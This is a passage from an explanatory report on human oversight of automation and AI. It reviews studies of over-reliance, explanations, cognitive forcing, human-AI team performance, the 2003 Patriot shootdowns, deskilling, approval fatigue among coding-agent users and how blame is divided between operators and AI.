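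The researchers then simulated a group by combining the answers of eight participants. With false cues from the fast AI, the group was right 74% of the time, compared with 100% with the slow AI. Combining answers helps less when the same cue has led many people to the same mistake. Real colleagues would also talk to one another, which could make the group more or less accurate.

Visibility was poor in every trial, so the experiment does not show how much workload adds to the problem. The older research that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed is still better evidence on workload. In those studies, complacency appeared when manual tasks competed for the operator's attention.

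### Why one session can mislead

Nearly all these results come from a few hours of use, and a plant needs to know what its operators will do after six months. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with repeated exposure. They propose that researchers measure four effects, each of which compares people with different histories at the same moment. These invented figures show how the effects could look in a plant after six months:

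| Operator's history | Correct decisions today |
|---|---|
| Has never had the AI | 80% |
| Uses the AI for the first time today | 88% |
| Has used the AI for six months and has it today | 82% |
| Has used the AI for six months and loses it today | 74% |

The *immediate effect* is the gain from first use, 88 − 80, or 8 percentage points. The *habituation effect* is the change in that gain after repeated use, 82 − 88, or a loss of 6 points. The *global effect* is their sum, the plant's net gain of 2 points from having the AI. The *skilling effect* is the change in how well people work without the AI once they are used to it, 74 − 80, or a loss of 6 points.

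A one-session study of this plant would report a benefit of 8 points, four times the true figure. It would also miss the danger Bainbridge described, that an outage would leave the operators worse off than if the plant had never bought the system.

A long trial can also mislead. Many trials decide at random, case by case, whether to show people the AI's output, so the unaided decisions come from people whom the AI has already changed. If occasional use changed the operators above as much as constant use, such a trial would compare 82% with 74% and again report an 8-point difference.

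Wang and Baiocchi's solution is to assign some people to have the AI throughout, others never to have it, and the rest to gain or lose it at staggered times. This requires more participants and assumes that nobody retrains the AI during the trial.

Habituation can also be beneficial. An AI might disrupt people's work at first but help them once they have learned how it behaves, and a one-session study would then underrate it. The paper offers a method and simulations but does not measure how real operators change over months, so it gives no reason to expect habituation to help rather than harm, or the reverse.

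### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to let the operator judge the AI's reasons as well as its conclusion. If the explanation shows that the AI recommended a shutdown because of one sensor she knows is broken, she can dismiss the recommendation.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, perhaps because people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence.

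Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that in five studies with 731 participants in total, explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. By this reasoning, an explanation that directs the night operator to one pressure gauge could help her. A ranked list of 200 sensor readings probably would not, because she wouldn't have time to work through it.

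In the quiz tournament, explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often, which supports a preference for evidence that people can check. Gor and colleagues also found that players favoured explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question's wording, although coherent reasoning was a better predictor of a correct answer. This was a correlation in one game, but it suggests how a fluent explanation could persuade people of a wrong answer.

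Among the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis, interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. A plant that adds untested explanations to its alarms could therefore increase over-reliance, and reading the explanations would take up some of the operator's ten minutes.

### Confidence scores

Confidence scores are meant to help the operator decide which outputs to check. If an AI that is right 66% of the time reports 66% confidence in every answer, its scores are no more useful to her than its overall accuracy figure. She needs scores that are higher when the AI is right than when it is wrong.

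*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) isolated this property by giving people advice from several AIs that were all 66% accurate but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The measure, AUC, is the chance that the AI is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The higher the AUC, the more often the person and AI together beat the better of the two alone. A 0.1 rise in AUC went with a gain of about two percentage points in their joint accuracy relative to the better of the two.

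However, confidence scores from different systems may not be comparable. This may be one reason the scores helped the quiz teams so little, since different people had built the teams' agents. Decisions that teams based on confidence were right only 52% of the time. A plant that buys its alarm system from one vendor and its planning agent from another could have the same problem, because a 90% score from one might indicate a lower chance of being right than an 80% score from the other.

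A system can also express doubt in words. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises work by Kim and colleagues, who found that people were less likely to over-rely on wrong answers containing phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", though the effect depended on the wording. Such phrases are useful only if they appear mainly on wrong answers. If every output carried one, operators might discount good advice along with bad, or stop noticing the warning.

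### Making people think first

*Cognitive forcing* tries to change the operator's habits rather than the information she receives. The interface interrupts her before she can accept the AI's advice, for example by making her commit to her own answer before it shows the AI's. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" have a similar purpose.

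In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people tended to trust and like the more effective designs less. A manager who chose an interface by asking operators which one they preferred might therefore pick the one that reduced over-reliance least. The benefit of forcing went mostly to people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking.

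The result does not carry over to every kind of decision. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients posed a risk of violence. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias that the AI's recommendations caused, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

A newer trial applied forcing to the plans that AI agents draw up before they act. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-generated plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Participants first judged whether the plan and draft were ready to use, then met one of these conditions and judged again:

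- *Assumptions* asked them to identify what the plan took for granted.
- *What if* asked how the result would change if a key step were different.
- *Both* put the two prompts one after the other.
- The control group saw no prompt.

The assumptions prompt reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental workload, but participants thought the what-if prompt was more helpful. Their preference again did not match what worked best. Using both prompts had no clear advantage and may have done harm.

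If an operator asks an agent to bring unit 3 to 80% load by six o'clock, an assumptions prompt might reveal that the plan depends on a standby pump that is out for repair. The trial gives some reason to try this, but its participants spent about an hour on the tasks, encountered only three errors and could earn a bonus for good feedback. An operator who answered the same prompt fifty times a week might soon stop reading it, as Mitchell and colleagues say people do with permission requests.

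### Whether the pair beats the better of the two

Even when a remedy reduces over-reliance, the operator and the AI together can still do worse than one of them would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023.

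They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. The combination beat people working alone by 0.64, but fell short of whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. The second average conceals large differences:

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People chose among set options | −0.27 |
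| People created content, such as text or images | +0.19, not clearly different from zero |
| The person alone was better than the AI alone | +0.46 |
| The AI alone was better than the person alone | −0.54 |

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a set of experiments that illustrates the last two rows. The AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer. If so, operators who are weaker at the task than the AI are the least able to judge when to overrule it, and helping such operators is a common reason to install an AI.

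Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference to these results. This is evidence against the idea that such features generally fix reliance, although an average could hide good designs that cancel out bad ones. The overall loss is also less certain than it appears from the headline figure. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 taken alone showed no overall effect.

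The same team repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and read the papers and extract the numbers. The results were similar, although the two analyses shared hardly any studies. Across 420 papers, human–AI combinations outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, combinations did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outliers.

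This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Teams in which the person and the AI handled different parts of the work tended to do better on both comparisons. These are correlations, and the researchers did not adjust for the number they tested. The automated method adds further uncertainty because the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

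How much the shortfall matters depends on whether the AI is allowed to act alone. If a plant must keep a person in charge for legal or safety reasons, the useful comparison is with a person working without the AI, and the AI usually helps. If the plant could fully automate the task, the shortfall is a reason to consider doing so. Even then, average accuracy does not show whether the errors people catch are the dangerous ones.

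Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 result says more about the experiments than about what people can learn. They re-examined the same 74 papers. The typical study had one session, 30 cases and no practice, and participants never found out whether their answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback. The averages below again compare the combination with the better of the two alone:

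| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| Studies where the AI gave explanations | −0.31 | +0.30 |

Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can find out which explanations to believe. This pattern fits the calibration view well, but the evidence is limited. The estimate for explanations with feedback is based on 24 results and could be zero, and none of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not.

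If they are right, an explanation feature will do little for the night operator unless the plant also tells her how her decisions turned out. After a shutdown, engineers could inspect the vessel and report whether the fault was real. For faults too rare to learn from this way, she would need simulator sessions in which the trainer tells her the right answer straight after each decision.

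## How often operators catch the AI's mistakes

Operators make omission errors when they miss a problem the AI did not flag (a failure of *monitoring*) and commission errors when they accept something the AI wrongly proposed (a failure of *review*). Most experiments on current AI measure review, which is easier to study because the operator decides at a definite moment. The best estimates of detection rates for monitoring come from studies of older automation.

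### Monitoring and review in the flight simulator

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people without pilot training fly a simulated aircraft. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system watched the engine gauges and corrected abnormal readings. They were supposed to notice and correct any abnormal readings the system failed to correct. The system's reliability stayed at either 87.5% or 56.25% for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

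Participants caught about 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and about 82% when it varied. They caught nearly all of the failures when monitoring the gauges was their only task. They could therefore see the failures, but missed them because the automation's constant reliability and their other tasks drew their attention away from the gauges.

Neville Moray later objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Someone who checks a gauge as often as its fault rate and the stakes warrant will still miss some faults, so to test for complacency, researchers need to compare how often people look with how often they should. The objection matters more for assigning blame than for safety, because the fault goes unnoticed either way. Even the more reliable automation in this experiment missed one abnormal reading in eight, so participants got far more practice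 at catching failures than a night operator does.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both kinds of error in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Eighty students flew a simple simulator, half of them with an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers said the aid was very reliable but imperfect, and that the gauges were always right.

| Situation | Without the aid | With the aid |
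|---|---|---|
| The aid failed to announce an event | 97% responded correctly | 59% responded correctly |
| The aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted | Not applicable | 35% responded correctly |

People without the aid had to watch the gauges and hardly missed anything, so the aid caused most of the omission errors in the first row. The second row has no such comparison because people without the aid received no false instructions. The participants were students doing a game-like task, but professional pilots in the flight-simulator studies described earlier also made both kinds of error.

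### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The Patriot is an older automated system that follows programmed rules. It tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can fire with or without a person's approval.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, flying straight at the battery. According to board of inquiry findings the British Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They saw a symbol on a screen but could not see the aircraft. They sent an electronic "friend or foe" query, received no reply, and fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

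The board found several reasons why the crew had so little to check the classification against:

- The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery had not loaded the codes for one of the two query modes it could have used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had a voice link through another battery but no shared picture of the air traffic around them.
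- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world. The board thought they should have been narrower, to match the threat from Iraq.
- The crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at recognising false alarms.

The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's flight path changed. But the crew believed a missile was about to hit them, so waiting would have looked reckless.

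Two days later, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar after his instruments warned him that it had locked on to his aircraft. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April a Patriot system mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile, and the battery shot it down, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

In 2005, a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a review of the Patriot missile system's performance in the 2003 Iraq war. The task force criticised the identification equipment and the poor links between units. It also thought the Patriot's largely automatic operation, designed for heavy missile attacks, was poorly suited to the war, and it recommended more operator involvement and control. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the system had misclassified only one sortie in 10,000,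 crews would still have faced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones.

Under signal detection theory, crews should have required strong evidence before firing because threats were so rare compared with friendly aircraft. Their training and the system's design instead encouraged them to fire on weak evidence. The Tornado shooting was a commission error, but it is poor evidence of inattention because the crew did check the aircraft. The only check available to them failed in a way that made it look hostile.

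### Reviewing suggestions from an AI

Unlike the Patriot crew, participants in most experiments on AI advice have the evidence in front of them and time to read it. In the largest experiment discussed here, *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States, recruited online, to check greenhouse gas emissions figures taken from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a value "according to the AI", which the participant marked correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote the suggested values themselves to control the errors.

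Everyone saw the same ten tables. The researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong value. The share of errors that people caught depended heavily on the type of error:

| What was wrong with the suggested value | Share caught |
|---|---|
| A spelling mistake, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or emissions category | About 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

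Another table suggests that the 31% reflects a poor understanding of the rules rather than deference to the AI. The AI's value in that table was correct, but people needed specialist knowledge to see why, and only 21% accepted it. People who did not understand the rules therefore accepted wrong values and rejected correct ones, and on that table they would have done better to defer. For a plant, this suggests that an operator will catch a garbled reading far more often than a plausible diagnosis based on incorrect chemistry. Telling her to be vigilant would not help much with that kind of diagnosis.

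The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence of automation bias, reporting that participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Both statements are accurate, but the full results in the original paper make the first less alarming. Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer wrong values than the other half, who only had to click, but also fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other half, and the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for other factors. Extra work that makes people reject fewer suggestions could still be dangerous where a missed error does far more harm than a needless correction.

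Participants who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values. This is a correlation, and fewer than half of the participants had answered the survey on AI. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth made no clear difference. It also didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. This is surprising, given that the quiz team muted an agent after one silly answer, but those players learned immediately that the agent was wrong, while the annotators never got feedback.

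The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot show how many of the missed errors the AI caused. Some people might have copied the wrong figure from the table even without a suggestion.

### Experts at their own work

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that much of the automation bias in the literature arises because participants, such as people paid a small fee to check tables, have little reason to care about the result. Of the ten studies it covers that reported such bias, five used online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Three others gave experts tasks like those they do at work and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found no bias also used experts on suitable tasks. But experts know more as well as care more,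 so this comparison cannot separate the effects of motivation and knowledge.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts, most of them with more than 15 years' experience. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, an estimate that helps laboratories decide whether a sample is suitable for genetic testing. Two weeks later, they judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The estimates came from a real AI, which was very accurate on about half of the images and clearly wrong on many of the others.

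Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. Of the 560 judgments made with the AI, 38 changed from right to wrong in line with bad advice, which the researchers call an automation bias rate of 7%. Another 29 changed from wrong to right in line with good advice. By this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, but the experts' average error also fell from about 14 percentage points to about 12.

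The 7% is the 38 harmful changes divided by all 560 judgments, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert was wrong to begin with, so it doesn't measure how often experts failed to catch the AI's errors. That rate depends on how many times the AI was wrong and the expert was initially right. To use invented numbers, if there were 190 such cases, the experts switched to the AI's wrong answer 20% of the time, and if there were only 76, they did so half the time.

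Some of the 38 changes may also have had nothing to do with the AI. People who estimate percentages by eye rarely give the same answer twice, so an estimate near 25% can easily cross that threshold on a second try. The experiment did not include a second round without AI, which would have shown how often this happens. The AI clearly had some influence, because the experts moved their final estimates towards its predictions, giving those predictions nearly as much weight as their own first estimates.

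The countdown did not make harmful changes more common, with 19 in each half, but the average error in those cases rose from 19 to 28 percentage points. With so few cases, this is only suggestive. Experts with more experience relied less on the AI, which would protect them from its errors but also make them miss some of its good advice.

### Skill after routine use of AI

Reviewing an AI's output also requires being able to do the task without it, a skill Bainbridge expected operators to lose. The best-known recent clinical evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), which studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI to highlight possible growths on the video image. It compared colonoscopies performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those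 performed without it in the three months after.

| Colonoscopies | Number | Share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

An adenoma is a growth that can become cancerous, so a lower detection rate may mean that doctors missed some. The rate in unaided examinations fell by six percentage points, about a fifth of its original level, and the fall persisted after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and centres.

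This looks like a harmful case of Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect. But the doctors were not randomly assigned to be exposed to AI, and they may also have been more rushed, because the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of equal length. The third row shows that doctors using the AI found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier, though that gap could be due to chance. If AI helps doctors find adenomas, as its makers intend, then something besides lost skill probably lowered the rate in those months.

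Three months is also a short time for doctors who have done thousands of procedures to lose a skill. They may instead have searched less actively because they had become used to the AI's prompts. That would be just as bad for the patient, but a hospital could probably reverse it more easily than a loss of skill. A trial that withheld AI from some doctors for a year would help to tell the two apart.

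### Supervising agents at work

Software developers were among the first to supervise AI agents daily, so their records offer the best view of what people do outside a laboratory. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for permission before each action by default. Users could also let it act without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience:

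| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needed no approval for any action | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% | About 9% |

A turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in strategy. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. In this report's terms, users move from review towards monitoring as they gain experience.

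The figures fit this interpretation but do not establish that the monitoring works. Users who find the agent reliable are more likely to stay for hundreds of sessions, so the experienced group may have differed from the start. Also, not every interruption is a caught mistake. In a sample of 500,000, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic used its own model to classify the reasons. The detection rate cannot be calculated because nobody knows how many mistakes passed without an interruption.

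*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the agent in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automatic classifier that Anthropic had built to replace these requests blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that the classifier missed.

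Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits the "approval fatigue" that Mitchell and colleagues describe, though testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that someone using an agent has to pursue her own goal while judging whether each step is safe. She is in much the same position as the participants in 1993 who had to fly the aircraft and watch the gauges.

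The 13.6% is probably lower than the rate for people working on something they care about. The testers were not using their own code, and they had less reason to fear a destructive command in a disposable test environment. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. It still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on. This advice makes sense only if people review much better when the stakes are high, which the experiment did not test.

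### Code review at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. The number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

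The number of people who reviewed code grew by only half, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The typical pull request had also grown, from 35 lines to 61. Human review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
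| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Nearly all of the lost human review was review with written comments. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while her approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have spread a fixed amount of careful attention over more work.

Yet the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The automated reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or the missing human comments may rarely have concerned serious defects. He and colleagues treat the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that these measures can miss defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. The company gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools, so most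 other firms have probably seen smaller changes.

A change in who does the work can easily look like a change in oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code in public projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. Pull requests with traces of AI were less likely than others to receive a human review, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor. A few prolific people whose work is seldom reviewed could produce that pattern, even if reviewers treated AI-written and human-written code alike.

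### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic takes this to suggest that many of them click without reading, while accepting that most requests are probably safe. The rate alone cannot settle the matter, as an invented example shows. Suppose two users each receive 1,000 requests, of which ten are dangerous:

| | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
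|---|---|---|---|
| User who reads each request | 9 of 10 | 21 of 990 | 97% |
| User who refuses 3% at random | 0.3 of 10 on average | 29.7 of 990 on average | 97% |

Two users can have identical approval rates even though one stops nearly every dangerous action and the other stops almost none. A careful user's approval rate should rise as the agent improves. Similarly, a reviewer who approves code without comment may have read every line and found nothing wrong.

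Users of the same product reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, so they do not approve every kind of request by reflex. But people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the rate is only weak evidence that they spot danger.

To tell the two users apart, an organisation needs cases where it already knows the right answer, such as dangerous requests planted at random in ordinary work. It also needs to know how often people refuse harmless requests, because someone who refused everything would catch every dangerous one. Anthropic published how often its testers caught dangerous requests, but not how often they refused harmless ones. If they refused 3% of harmless requests, roughly the rate for ordinary users, their sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.8, compared with 1.0 for the weaker inspectors in Douer and Meyer's experiment.

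Software automatically records the time spent on each decision, but that time is a poor substitute for measuring how often operators catch mistakes. In the annotation experiment, people spent an average of 55 seconds on a screen whether they judged it correctly or not. A decision made in half a second is still a bad sign.

To measure how well operators monitor the AI, the chemical plant would need to compare its alarm log with an independent record of faults, from inspections or sensors that do not feed the AI. When the manager cancelled the hourly gauge round, the plant lost one of its few ways to find faults that both the AI and the operator were missing.

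## Whom observers blame and credit

When both the AI and the operator miss a fault, managers, investigators, journalists and the families of anyone hurt have to decide whose failure it was. They may know only that a person and an AI worked together and that something went wrong. Elish's account of the moral crumple zone implies that they will mostly blame the person. Her evidence was a few famous accidents, but psychologists have since asked several thousand people similar questions about blame. The answers depend heavily on what people know about the failure and on how the researchers ask.

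### Reasons to expect either answer

Observers might well blame the AI. Many people distrust algorithms, and some turn against one after seeing it make a mistake. Blaming an AI is also convenient, because it can't defend itself and an employee who blames it avoids blaming herself or a colleague. Psychologists call the habit of taking credit for successes and denying responsibility for failures the *self-serving bias*.

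But blaming an AI won't satisfy an observer who wants someone to apologise or lose a job. Sparrow argued that nobody can punish a machine, so that observer has to look for a person. The operator usually has the authority to overrule the AI, at least formally, and it is easy to say afterwards that she should have done so. People also tend to put less blame on someone who had little choice, such as an employee following orders. If observers think an AI can only do what its makers and users have set it up to do, they may excuse it for the same reason.

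### The loan-team experiments

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compared these predictions in four online experiments with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that assessed loan applications and decided how much to lend. One member was always human, and the other was an AI system for some participants and a second employee for the rest. Participants then learned that an audit had found the team responsible for a mistake, such as basing customers' borrowing limits on their backgrounds. Nothing in the story indicated which member had caused the mistake.

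Participants divided the responsibility by moving a slider between the two members. A score of 100 put all of it on the first human, who was the participant in some versions and another employee in others.

| Experiment and mistake | Whose share | With a human teammate | With an AI teammate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discrimination | Participant's own | 40.8 | 47.8 | 7.0 |
| 2: falsified financial information | Another employee's | 51.4 | 64.6 | 13.2 |
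| 2: wrong file numbers | Another employee's | 53.8 | 65.0 | 11.1 |
| 3: loans that customers could not repay | Participant's own | 48.5 | 58.9 | 10.4 |
| 4: discrimination | Participant's own | 45.3 | 55.6 | 10.3 |
| 4: discrimination | Another employee's | 55.1 | 64.1 | 9.0 |

In every comparison, observers assigned the human a larger share of responsibility when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person. Nyilasy and colleagues call this *AI-induced human responsibility* and report increases of 7 to 14 points. The correct maximum is probably 13. For the AI team that falsified information, they report 65.6 in their summary table but 64.6 in their text, and only the lower figure fits the average effect they report for that experiment.

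The seriousness of the mistake made no clear difference, since people judged misfiled applications much as they judged falsified ones. Participants in the fourth experiment did show the self-serving bias, taking 8 to 10 points less responsibility than they gave to an employee called Jo in the same position. But they still took more responsibility when their teammate was an AI.

The first experiment provides the weakest support for the effect. Its participants gave themselves 47.8 points, so on average they still put slightly more than half of the responsibility on the AI. The standard deviation of their answers was 33 points, compared with 29 for answers spread evenly over the entire scale, so many participants must have taken either nearly all of the responsibility or hardly any.

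### Autonomy, minds and self-worth

Nyilasy and colleagues think the effect arises because people see the AI as less free to choose. In the second experiment, participants used sliders to rate which team member had more freedom, independence and say in how to do the work. They put the human at about 70 out of 100 when paired with an AI and about 53 when paired with a human colleague. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate factor, this perceived autonomy accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 extra points of responsibility.

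The fourth experiment did not support a rival explanation, that people excuse an AI because they think it has less of a mind. Participants rated whether the teammate could tell right from wrong, understand feelings, remember things and make plans. They rated the AI well below the human colleague, but these ratings did not predict how they divided the responsibility. The third experiment tested whether working with an AI makes people feel less valuable at work, so that they own up to mistakes to compensate. Participants did not feel significantly more threatened by the AI than by a human colleague, and those who felt more threatened took less responsibility.

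The case for autonomy over minds is weaker than it looks, because the researchers measured the two differently. Participants rated autonomy on the same kind of slider, between the same two parties, that they had just used for responsibility, but they rated minds on a seven-point scale for the teammate alone. Anyone who tended to favour one end of the slider would have done so both times, which would link the autonomy and responsibility ratings. The researchers did not vary how much freedom the AI had in the story, which would have been a more direct test.

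All the cases were imaginary and came from one industry, and participants faced no consequences for their answers. The researchers also did not publicly fix their hypotheses and analyses in advance (preregistration). Still, the same result appeared in four samples and held when the researchers changed the mistake or the point of view, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

### What a shared slider can conceal

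With a person at one end of a slider and an AI at the other, researchers learn how people divide responsibility between the two. They do not learn how much people blame either one. The figures below are invented, and assume that observers could rate each party's blame separately from 0 to 100:

| Team | Blame for the operator | Blame for the teammate | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 80 | 80 | 50% |
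| Operator and AI | 80 | 60 | 57% |
| Operator and AI, with less blame for both | 60 | 40 | 60% |

The operator's share is her blame divided by the total, so in the second row it is 80 / (80 + 60). It has risen by seven points, as much as in the first loan experiment, because observers blame an AI less than they would blame a colleague. They blame the operator exactly as much as before. In the third row her share is higher still, even though her blame has fallen by a quarter. Her share would matter if the bank had a fixed penalty to divide up, but whether she kept her job would probably depend more on how much blame she received.

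People do not seem to treat blame as a fixed sum when they don't have to. In *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame?*, Schoenherr and Thomson (2024) asked university students to rate the responsibility of operators, developers and the AI for failures of automation, and the three ratings added up to more than 100%. Such a total can be sensible, because if two guards both fall asleep and a thief walks in, each may deserve full blame. Schoenherr and Thomson, however, take it as a sign that the students were not wholly rational.

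*Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that resembles the second row. Its 428 participants played drone operators in a simulation. Some chose where to shoot down a drone carrying a bomb towards a football stadium, and others chose where to deliver gas masks after an explosion at a chemical factory. They knew how many people were at each location and the chance of killing or saving them, and had 30 seconds to decide. A human expert helped with four decisions and an AI with another four. Participants then rated how morally responsible each party was for the collateral damage, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very).

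Tolmeijer and colleagues' participants rated the human expert's responsibility at 4.4 on average and the AI's at 2.6, but held themselves equally responsible in both cases. On a single slider, the same answers would have looked like a shift of responsibility from the AI to the person. This doesn't prove the same thing happened in the loan experiments. Tolmeijer and colleagues' participants had learned during training that they were ultimately responsible for the outcome, which may have kept their ratings of themselves steady. They were also judging their own decisions in a game, while at least half of the readers in the second and fourth loan experiments judged someone else's.

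The drone players could also blame people outside the team. They gave the AI's programmer a blame rating of 3.7 and its seller 3.8, both higher than the AI's rating. Participants in the loan experiments had no way to blame the vendor or the bank's managers. In a similar experiment about the reactor rupture, participants could not have blamed the vendor who retrained the model or the manager who cancelled the gauge round.

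### When observers know who made the mistake

The loan stories did not state the cause, so participants had to rely on their general ideas about people and AI. Other researchers have described the mistake.

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2019) asked people to assign blame when a car killed a pedestrian. A primary and a secondary driver shared control of the car, and either could be a machine. When only one driver made an error, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. People blamed the machine less when it and a human both made errors.

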